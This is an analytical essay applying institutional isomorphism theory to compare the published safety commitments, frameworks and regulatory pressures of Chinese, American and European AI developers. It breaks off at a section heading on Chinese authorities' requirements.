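# Institutional isomorphism and the safety practice of AI developers in China and the West

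## What is institutional isomorphism, and how would it apply to AI developers?

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other for reasons other than efficiency. The American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published the theory in the *American Sociological Review* in 1983. Their article was later republished in English as DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The Iron Cage Revisited*, and in Russian translation as Димаджио and Пауэлл (2010). DiMaggio and Powell found the similarity of organisations more puzzling than their variety, which many organisation theorists at the time were trying to explain. American publishers of college textbooks, for example, were varied at first but came to follow one of two models, the large bureaucratic generalist or the small specialist.

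The "iron cage" of the title is Max Weber's image for bureaucracy, which he thought spread mainly because capitalist firms competed with each other. DiMaggio and Powell argued that by the late twentieth century the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main cause, and that they made organisations more alike without necessarily making them work better.

AI developers look like a good case for the theory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete hard with one another. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, works under a government that competes with the United States over the same technology. Each of the four has published a document that names catastrophic dangers from advanced AI, describes tests for them and sets out what the developer will do if a model proves dangerous. None of them could have learned from experience that such a document prevents this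 kind of catastrophe. They may have reached the same approach independently, or they may have copied one another, been pressured by governments or hired the same sort of people.

### The safety terms

A developer trains a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. *Safety training* usually follows. People or other models score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring answers more likely. This teaches a chatbot to refuse requests such as one for a nerve-agent recipe.

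A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests what harm a model could do without safeguards, either when misused or when acting on its own. Testers might measure how much a model helps a novice plan the production of a pathogen, or whether it can break into a practice computer network. A higher score means the model is more capable of harm. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The promised response might be tighter security around the model's weights, a restricted release or a halt to training.

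Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model. Others release *open weights*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

Two meanings of "safety" matter here. *Severe-risk safety* is work to prevent large-scale harm from capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. *Content security* is the duty under Chinese regulation to keep illegal or politically forbidden material out of training data and model outputs. A developer can be strict about one and careless about the other, so two companies that both describe a model as safe may have done quite different work.

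### What counts as a field

DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to converge within an *organisational field*, the set of organisations that deal with, watch and take account of one another, rather than everywhere. They include key suppliers, customers and regulators in the field, as well as rivals that make similar products. They preferred this to a narrower unit, such as competing firms alone, because a regulator or a supplier can shape a company at least as much as a competitor can.

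They also insist that researchers discover a field's boundaries from evidence rather than assume them. A field forms through four developments: organisations deal with each other more; some come to dominate and recognisable alliances appear; each has more information to keep up with; and the participants become aware that they are engaged in a common enterprise.

Developers in the United States plainly meet this description, as do developers in China, but it is much less clear that the two groups form one field. A lab in Beijing and a lab in San Francisco answer to different regulators and rarely sign contracts with each other, though they read much of the same research and recognize each other as rivals.

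Drawing on network theory, DiMaggio and Powell call organisations *connected* if they have transactions with each other, such as contracts, joint membership of an association or staff who move between them. Organisations are *structurally equivalent* if they have similar ties to the same third parties, even if they have no ties to each other. For example, two banks under one regulator are equivalent even if they never do business together. Chinese and Western developers are only weakly connected, and they are not fully equivalent because many of the third parties differ. It is probably safest to assume that they form two national fields that overlap in research. In that case, the theory gives a strong reason to expect similarity within each country and a weaker reason to expect it across the border.

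Once a field has formed, early adopters of a new practice usually want better performance. As the practice spreads, it passes a threshold after which adopting it mainly brings *legitimacy*, meaning that outsiders accept the organisation as a proper one of its kind. Each manager still has a sensible reason to adopt the practice, but together their decisions make the organisations in the field more alike.

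The best evidence DiMaggio and Powell cite for the threshold is Lynne Zucker and Pamela Tolbert's study of civil service reform in American cities. Early on, characteristics such as a city's size, its number of immigrants and the strength of its local reform movement predicted whether it reformed. Later they did not, because by then any proper city was expected to have a reformed civil service. The same test would suit safety frameworks. If the theory holds, the first developers to write one should have had their own reasons, such as founders' worries about catastrophe, and late adopters should have few characteristics in common.

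### Three mechanisms

The *coercive mechanism* makes organisations similar through law, or through formal or informal pressure from those they depend on. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), on which DiMaggio and Powell drew, gives workplace safety as an example. Companies put up No Smoking signs and set up safety departments because without them they risk a charge of negligence and, at the extreme, the state closing their buildings. For an AI developer, the equivalent could be a statute that requires a safety framework, or a large customer that will not buy without one.

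In the *mimetic mechanism*, organisations become similar by copying others when it is unclear what works. DiMaggio and Powell report an analysis by David Knoke, who found that regional differences in municipal reform came from cities imitating neighbours that had reformed earlier, not from differences in who lived there. An AI company with three months to produce a safety framework, which has never seen one tested by a real emergency, will be tempted to start from a respected rival's.

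The *normative mechanism* makes organisations similar through shared education, professional networks and standards of good work. Meyer and Rowan describe how academic psychology developed a theory of personnel selection and certified people to apply it, after which personnel departments appeared in many kinds of organisations. The specialists brought the practice with them, so firms did not have to copy one another. Researchers who learned at university to attack a model with adversarial prompts would likewise take that practice to whichever lab hired them.

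DiMaggio and Powell warn that these types are analytical and that an observer cannot always separate them in practice. For example, an outside body may require an organisation to carry out a task and specify which profession must do it, which puts both coercive and normative pressure on the organisation to match its peers. The sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein later used this problem to criticise how researchers had applied the theory.

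Powerful organisations also try to shape the rules that everyone must follow. Car manufacturers, in Meyer and Rowan's example, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. Suppose that an AI developer adopts a framework voluntarily, rivals imitate it, and the developer then persuades a legislature to require one from everybody. Someone who studied the industry only after the law passed would see coercion and miss the earlier imitation. Jens Beckert, another sociologist, has argued that the same pressures can also make organisations less alike.

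### When to expect likeness

The general claim that organisations influence each other would be hard to test, so DiMaggio and Powell added hypotheses about when organisations should become more alike. These concern dependence on concentrated resources, unclear goals, uncertain technology, and the strength of professions and of the field itself.

The theory predicts that an organisation that relies heavily on another for money, materials or permission will come to fit that organisation's expectations, especially if it has no alternative. An AI lab is most likely to depend in this way on the state, which can withhold a licence or a contract, and on the few companies that supply advanced chips and rented computing power. Labs that depend on the same government should therefore grow alike, but labs that depend on different governments should do so only to the extent that those governments want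 the same things. This makes it harder to explain worldwide similarity by dependence on governments.

When nobody can say reliably which methods produce which results, organisations can be expected to copy others that they believe are successful. Safety training fits this description fairly well, since developers can see that it changes a model's answers but find it hard to show that the change will hold in situations they have not tested. Newcomers would therefore be expected to copy famous labs more than famous labs copy them, and sometimes to adopt features that are of no use to them. National borders should not hinder this much, because a developer only needs to read what another lab has published.

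Ambiguous goals should also encourage imitation. A lab can measure whether it has halved the cost of an answer, but it has no such measure of whether its models are "safe and beneficial". Adopting a rival's published thresholds gives it a definition of success and avoids an internal argument about what the thresholds should be.

The remaining predictors concern people. Organisations that rely on academic credentials when choosing staff should become more alike, because they select people who have learned the same things in the same places. AI labs recruit heavily from doctoral programmes in machine learning, so they should come to share methods, including across borders to the extent that the training is international. Organisations whose managers take part in trade and professional associations should also become more alike. This prediction applies only among an association's members, so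 an association with only American members gives no reason to expect a company in Hangzhou to become more like them.

### Likeness that the market produces

*Competitive isomorphism* is similarity that arises because market competition, rather than institutional pressure, removes or penalises organisations that do otherwise. For example, a chatbot that insults its users loses them, so every surviving vendor will have trained its chatbot not to, even if no law required it and no rival had done it first. DiMaggio and Powell associate this view with the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who emphasised selection, in which badly adapted organisations fail and the survivors look alike. DiMaggio and Powell accept that this view describes fields with free and open competition and may account for the early adoption of an innovation. But they think it is incomplete for modern organisations,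 which compete for political power and legitimacy as well as for customers.

Organisations in the same field mostly use a similar technical base, and DiMaggio and Powell concede in a footnote that they did not try to weigh technically useful changes against other kinds of change. This is a serious gap for AI, because developers in both countries train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods, and similar models may have similar faults that call for similar repairs. If two labs teach their models to refuse requests for malware, the simplest explanation is that both models would otherwise write it. The institutional account is better at explaining features that performance cannot, such as shared wording, a shared list of risks or a shared number of danger levels.

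### Structures for show

Six years before DiMaggio and Powell, John Meyer and Brian Rowan had asked the more basic question of why organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes. They doubted the standard answer, that formal structure coordinates work, because many studies had found rules that people broke, decisions that nobody implemented and inspections too vague to control anything.

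Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Modern societies hold firm ideas about what a responsible organisation looks like, and an organisation that builds the expected structure gains trust, money and a better chance of survival. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas *myths* because people take them for granted as the proper way to pursue some end, without checking the results; the ideas need not be false. For example, perhaps nobody in a company reads or believes its econometric forecasts, but they reassure investors and, if the plan fails, help managers show that they acted prudently. An AI company could use a safety framework in the same way to defend its conduct before a regulator or a court.

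An organisation's structure can get in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that enforced all of them would mostly produce a public record of its inconsistency. So organisations resort to *decoupling*, in which they adopt a policy or structure for show while daily work goes on without it. Meyer and Rowan list several signs of decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. Goals shift from results to categories, so that hospitals undertake to treat patients rather than cure them. Performance data are no longer visible, and inspections become ceremonial. Outsiders such as boards and government agencies often cooperate, because accepting a credential is easier than checking what lies behind it.

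Meyer and Rowan conclude that organisations in one industry tend to have similar formal structures but may still differ greatly in what they do. Matching documents from Chinese and Western developers are therefore evidence about their formal structures, but not about whether their practices match.

Decoupling need not be fraud. Meyer and Rowan stress that staff in such organisations typically act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and they take no position on whether the arrangement is bad for society. They also expect the degree of decoupling to vary across a range. Organisations whose output is easy to judge depend on efficiency to survive and keep structure and work closely aligned. At the other end of the range are organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to judge and which depend on confidence to survive.

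Some of an AI developer's work seems easy to measure and some seems hard. Customers can measure how well a model writes code within an afternoon, but nobody can easily measure how much a safety team has reduced the chance of a disaster. Decoupling should therefore be more likely in safety work than in product work, and most likely where outsiders cannot see the tests. A company that lets independent testers examine its models and publish what they find gives up much of the protection that decoupling provides.

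### Earlier uses on AI organisations

Researchers have already applied these ideas to AI companies, mainly by interviewing people who work there. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American start-ups, in fields from health care to agriculture. Many of the entrepreneurs cared about scientific rigour, but their investors and clients often could not judge it or cared more about the business. So the entrepreneurs used the language of "AI" to sell their companies and kept to stricter standards in their own work. Thirteen of them treated "AI" as having no precise technical meaning, and one said, "It's just a buzz word". The entrepreneurs widely believed that the label helped a company, though few could explain how or give a concrete example. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan mean by a myth.

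These founders described conduct more careful than their marketing, the reverse of the usually suspected decoupling, in which a company's public commitments are better than its conduct. They were describing themselves, however, and interviews cannot show whether the careful work took place. Winecoff and Watkins also borrow from the management scholar Christine Oliver the point that organisations under pressure can do more than conform or pretend to. They can also bargain over it, defy it openly or try to take control of it. The start-up founders were selective in this way. They generally welcomed privacy regulation, which matched their own values, but had more mixed feelings about the approval process for AI medical devices.

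Larger companies have full-time responsible AI staff. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who held such jobs or had recently held them. They had made real progress in building procedures, including standard pre-release steps, documentation and reusable technical tools, but found it harder to change products. They had no authority over the products, they struggled to make the case for addressing harms that had not yet happened, and their aims conflicted with launch dates. They could persuade product teams by arguing that a regulator would require a change or that it would improve quality. Concerns that fitted neither argument tended not to lead to changes.

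This finding complicates the idea that decoupling is only for show. The ethics procedures that Ahlawat and colleagues describe existed, and people spent their working days on them. The decoupling occurred later, between the procedures and the product. An AI developer could likewise run every evaluation its framework promises and still release the same model it would have released without them.

McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, studied convergence directly, in a far more regulated sector. He interviewed nine practitioners from different organisations in British finance to find out where their management of AI risk was similar and where it differed. He reports that their existing risk frameworks varied in how ready they were for AI, and that some approaches to the risks were prevalent. Coercive isomorphism should be more likely in finance because banks already have mature routines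 for checking their statistical models, but McGee notes that coherent guidance on AI was still lacking. Nine interviews are too few to establish which pressure produced which similarity. Each of these three projects also drew its interviewees from a single country, so none can show whether similarities extend across borders.

In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI tools can make organisations alike from within, whereas all three of the 1983 mechanisms act from outside, through governments, other organisations or professions. A tool that learns from the pooled data of all its users will favour whatever suits the average user, as when an email program completes "I hope" with "this finds you well" for everybody. Endacott and Leonardi are writing about ordinary offices, where software schedules meetings or screens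 job applicants, but their argument would apply more strongly to AI developers that train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Two companies' chatbots might then refuse the same request in nearly the same words, even if neither company had read the other's policy.

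## What do the safety policies of Chinese and Western developers have in common on paper?

Most leading developers in China and the West have signed one of two voluntary lists of safety promises. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, released the second in December 2024.

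Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Most were American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Mistral came from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. The only Chinese signatory at the time was Zhipu, a Beijing start-up now called Z.ai. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

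The Chinese list had seventeen signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Three companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed both sets of promises.

### The two lists compared

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared the Seoul commitments with the Chinese list and found similar promises in "sometimes identical language". He concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese list. He reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so some of those companies probably knew the text.

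AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds both lists in English, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Their wording supports Singer's account. The Seoul signatories promise to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the Chinese signatories promise to describe "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to build AI that helps with major global problems. That promise is not obviously necessary in a safety pledge, so its presence in both lists is good evidence of borrowing.

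The commitments match less closely in what they require signatories to do. Both groups promise *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails. Only the Seoul text fits Singer's description of this as a shared promise to look for severe threats. The Chinese signatories promise to red-team models before each release or update. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep that promise without testing whether its model helps anyone make a weapon. The Seoul signatories also accept external red-teaming, while the Chinese signatories mention only dedicated experts.

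The Chinese text is more concrete about safety staff. Each signatory promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and to set up a specialised team, whereas the Seoul signatories promise only to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Both groups also promise security measures. The Seoul signatories promise to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, while the Chinese signatories promise to encrypt business data, watch for poisoned training data (material planted to corrupt a model) and run regular mock attacks on their infrastructure. The Chinese signatories also promise suitable safety measures when they release open-source models. The Seoul text doesn't cover open-source releases, even though Meta and Mistral, which had both released open weights, signed it.

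Two central promises in the Seoul text have no counterpart in the Chinese one. Seoul signatories agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. They also agree to publish a safety framework explaining all this. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", with nothing about what happens when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and wanted to signal that its earlier crackdown on technology companies was over. This is plausible, but he cites no one involved in the drafting.

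A revised Chinese list followed in July 2025, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, printed it in Chinese and English. The signatories now also promise to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the change as a slight expansion and notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. The new version omits the 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the only part of the earlier list that came close to addressing loss of control. Neither version contains a threshold or a condition for halting.

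### What individual developers have published

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks, so their policies can be compared more closely. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: the three Chinese companies, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

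Even the twelve published frameworks vary. All of them include safeguards for deployed models and some arrangement for accountability, but only nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere's framework lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while most of the others list weapons of mass destruction.

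The next table covers the nine developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute is an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Google DeepMind is based in London but counts as American here because Google owns it. The entries for American developers combine the institute's findings with METR's comparison, and some details may have changed since. For example, METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, five versions after the one METR compared. DeepSeek had no framework in July but published a policy on 3 December 2026, described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

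| Element | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named severe risks | All five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI) name cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add automated AI research. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI add misalignment or loss of control. | DeepSeek: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control. Z.ai and Alibaba: no published framework. | Mistral: no published framework. |
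| Thresholds | All five. | DeepSeek: three tiers, set by comparison with other developers' models, plus red lines. Z.ai: promised in Seoul, none published. Alibaba: "baselines" promised in 2024. | Mistral: promised in Seoul, none published. |
| Halt conditions | All five for deployment, and all except xAI for development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone. | DeepSeek: no release if it judges the risks unacceptable. Z.ai: promised in Seoul, none published. Alibaba: none. | Mistral: promised in Seoul, none published. |
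| Outside testing | Anthropic: commitment to third-party audits. OpenAI: a range of outside testers. Meta: rewards for outsiders who find flaws, including catastrophic ones. | DeepSeek: may invite outside experts onto its committee. Z.ai: external red-teaming promised in Seoul. Alibaba: no promise in the 2024 list. | Mistral: external red-teaming promised in Seoul. |
| Governance body | All five describe some form of oversight. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which its leadership can overrule. | DeepSeek: ethics committee of at least seven. Z.ai and Alibaba: safety leader and team promised in 2024, no structure published. | Mistral: no published structure. |
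| Disclosure | All five publish a framework. All except xAI answered the institute's 2026 survey. | DeepSeek: 12-page policy summary. Z.ai: no framework, but answered the survey. Alibaba: neither. | Mistral: neither. |

Chinese models undergo outside tests that their developers' policies do not mention. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released safety evaluations of fifteen models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. Most of the results are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so outsiders cannot tell which models did badly.

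As Mistral's column shows, a French company that signed the Seoul commitments has published no more of a framework than Alibaba, which did not sign, so the division is not simply between China and the West. The Future of Life Institute gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe, though it graded DeepSeek five months before the new policy. On paper, the policies of a handful of large American developers are the most alike, and those of the others resemble them to varying degrees.

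In 2024, the clearest difference between the two lists was in their halt conditions. That difference has since narrowed, because DeepSeek has added a condition for withholding a release and four American developers have backed away from pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of those four now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. If the policies continue to converge, the shared commitment may be weaker than the one made in Seoul.

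The similarity of the risks named in the frameworks is harder to explain than the frameworks' existence. Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks, so it is unsurprising that many did. But the Seoul text refers only to "severe risks" without saying which, and developers still chose much the same few. Almost every framework includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, also named both. This overlap need not mean imitation, since these may be the worst things a capable model could help someone do.

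South Korean and Gulf signatories are a useful comparison because their home governments are neither American nor Chinese. G42's framework is close to the American pattern, with thresholds for biological threats and offensive hacking and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, and gives conditions for halting deployment, but METR found no capability thresholds in it. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi like G42, had published no framework by the end of 2025. A company can therefore adopt the American pattern even if its home government is not American, but companies in the same country that signed the same text can still write quite different documents.

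### Does 安全 mean safety?

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so its English translation varies. In the bilingual text of July 2025, 安全 testing becomes "security and safety testing", data 安全 becomes "data security", and a phrase about making models 安全 and reliable becomes "safety and reliability". English readers can't see that the same word is behind all three, and may mistake a promise to protect servers for a promise to prevent catastrophe.

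Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, calls the similarity Singer found an "imagined convergence". He cites the generative-AI standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must test their models against 31 main risks, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that they update monthly. Violations of the Communist Party's "core socialist values" are listed first. The standards also call for red-teaming, so a Chinese company can use the term to mean testing whether its chatbot gives acceptable answers about Taiwan. By Colville's count, ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standards. A generative-AI standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Baidu, Ant and iFlytek among its drafters.

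Colville presents Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, as a leading voice on the other side. Sheehan argues that 安全 is ambiguous in Chinese policy documents and has begun to include international concerns, such as the risk that AI could threaten human existence. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) offers some support, finding that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out risks and ways to reduce them, discusses catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth than the first.

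These positions are less opposed than they sound, since a word can take on new concerns and keep its old ones. But neither quite fits the 2024 list. Its six clauses mostly concern ordinary corporate security and reliability, such as encrypted data, tested infrastructure and models that work in hospitals and banks. They barely touch on catastrophe and do not mention political content. Colville argues from context that companies already required by law to censor their models would not need to promise it again, and that their staff would naturally read 安全 with that duty in mind. This seems right, but it is evidence about the list's readers more than about its text.

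Later documents support Sheehan's view. When a company names chemical weapons or loss of control as risks, it matters much less whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". DeepSeek's policy names both risks. Its Chinese title, as given in Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses the term "systemic risk" and does not contain 安全.

### Measuring the company a word keeps

Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to settle the question of meaning with statistics in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They used these counts to build a network for each jurisdiction,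 with terms as points and strong associations as links.

To measure association they used normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of windows that contain term $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. The score is 1 if the terms only appear together and 0 if they appear together no more often than chance would predict.

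In the EU texts, the term most closely associated with "safety" was "health", at 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the term most closely associated with 安全 was "stability", at 0.24, followed by "evaluation" and "rights and interests". Guo and Zhang also found that the terms with the most influential connections concerned certification procedures in the EU, sectors such as education and employment in the United States, and generated content and its labelling in China. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as a flow of information to keep stable. They call this *structural incommensurability* and argue that technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

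Most of these scores are based on small counts. The sliding window of 15 terms can count each occurrence of a word up to 15 times. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", so the top American result is probably based on a single mention. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or perhaps nine mentions. Only the European link between safety and health is based on a large number of cases, with "health" appearing in 975 windows.

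The comparison is also uneven because the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, while the English texts use a separate word for security and the analysis centres on "safety" alone. Some of the divergence therefore comes from translation rather than from policy. A fairer test would merge the two English words and check whether the American and European results still differed as much from the Chinese one.

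This study can only describe governments' language. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials enforce. Company policies may differ from those texts even more. The study also finds differences between the EU and the United States, yet the French developer Mistral signed the same commitments in Seoul as OpenAI. None of the twenty terms most closely associated with safety in each set of texts names a weapon or the loss of human control, so the study reveals very little about whether Chinese and American developers mean the same thing by those risks.

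## Do governments' demands make the labs alike?

Government pressure can make organisations alike if they answer to the same authority, or to different authorities that demand the same things. No authority governs both Chinese and American AI developers, and none is likely to soon. In November 2026, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Government pressure can therefore explain similarities between Chinese and American developers only if their governments make similar demands about severe risks.

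For governments' demands to have made the labs alike, the demands must also have come before the shared practices. A law cannot have caused a practice that developers adopted years earlier, though fear of a law might have. Once in force, a law can also stop developers from giving the practice up.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

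Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must write a safety and security framework and apply it to four named *systemic risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. They may develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

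The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The company must describe the allocation in its framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories had to interpret the allocation rule themselves until October 2026, when the Commission published this guidance because it thought the rule was the part of the commitment that most needed clarifying.

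The Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Signatories of the Code send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to manage the risks. This may be why Mistral, a signatory, has not published a framework.

### What California and New York require

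The main American laws come from states. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet binding in early December 2026.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compared both laws with other state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. (The paper gives January 2027 as the start date of SB 53, but that is the date for RAISE.) Both laws apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, assess their models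 for catastrophic risks, take measures against those risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 generally gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while RAISE gives them 72 hours. Unlike RAISE, SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers to the authorities.

The states define catastrophe narrowly, as an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risks they name are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and loss of control over the model. These overlap with three of the EU's four risks. The fourth is manipulation.

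The American laws also cover fewer models. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above the American threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between that threshold and the European one of $10^{25}$. Both counts are probably too low, since most leading developers no longer disclose how much computing they use.

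### Law that followed practice

CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. The bills' history supports this. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. An early version of RAISE would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk and required outside evaluation, but legislators removed both provisions. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Instead of requiring outside evaluation, the final texts of both laws require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

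The remaining requirements were largely things the biggest developers already did. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and most of the Seoul signatories had published theirs before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had also proposed its own transparency framework as a model for legislators while they were debating the state bills. Meyer and Rowan described car manufacturers similarly trying to influence the legal standards for cars.

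Companies and governments seem to have influenced each other. CSIS calls this "coevolution", because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped to shape the American and European texts at the same time. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which came after Anthropic's first framework but before OpenAI's, set the threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations that the states later used. Developers also knew in 2024 that stricter laws were possible, and some may have published a framework partly to make those laws look unnecessary, which would still be coercion even though the laws never passed.

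The Seoul summit was a milder form of government pressure. Two governments asked companies for public promises, and several companies then wrote frameworks they might not have written otherwise. But CSIS thinks the text of the promises was probably negotiated with the companies. Several of the twenty signatories had published no framework by the end of 2025 and suffered no obvious penalty.

Law is more convincing as a reason why the similarity lasts. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" among legislatures, in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards SB 53 once it was final. SB 53 has a similar effect on companies, because a large developer in California can no longer simply withdraw its framework. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the four American developers that retreated from pledges to pause unilaterally did not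 break the law by doing so.

Illinois is a partial exception to the CSIS finding. Its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation, which goes beyond what many developers do now. If the requirement survives, audits could become a clear case of a law making developers' practices similar.

### Can European law reach Chinese developers?

The AI Act can in principle reach Chinese developers, because it covers any company that offers a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Releasing open weights does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk. The AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk when it falls below the computing threshold, and CSIS thinks this power could apply to DeepSeek. But the first list of the Code's signatories, published in August 2025, contained no Chinese developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on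 it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. There seems to be no public evidence that a Chinese lab has changed its severe-risk testing to satisfy the Act. The best hint of European influence is that the risks in DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 correspond closely to the Code's four, but DeepSeek could equally have taken them from reading the Code, without any legal pressure.

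### What Chinese authorities ask for
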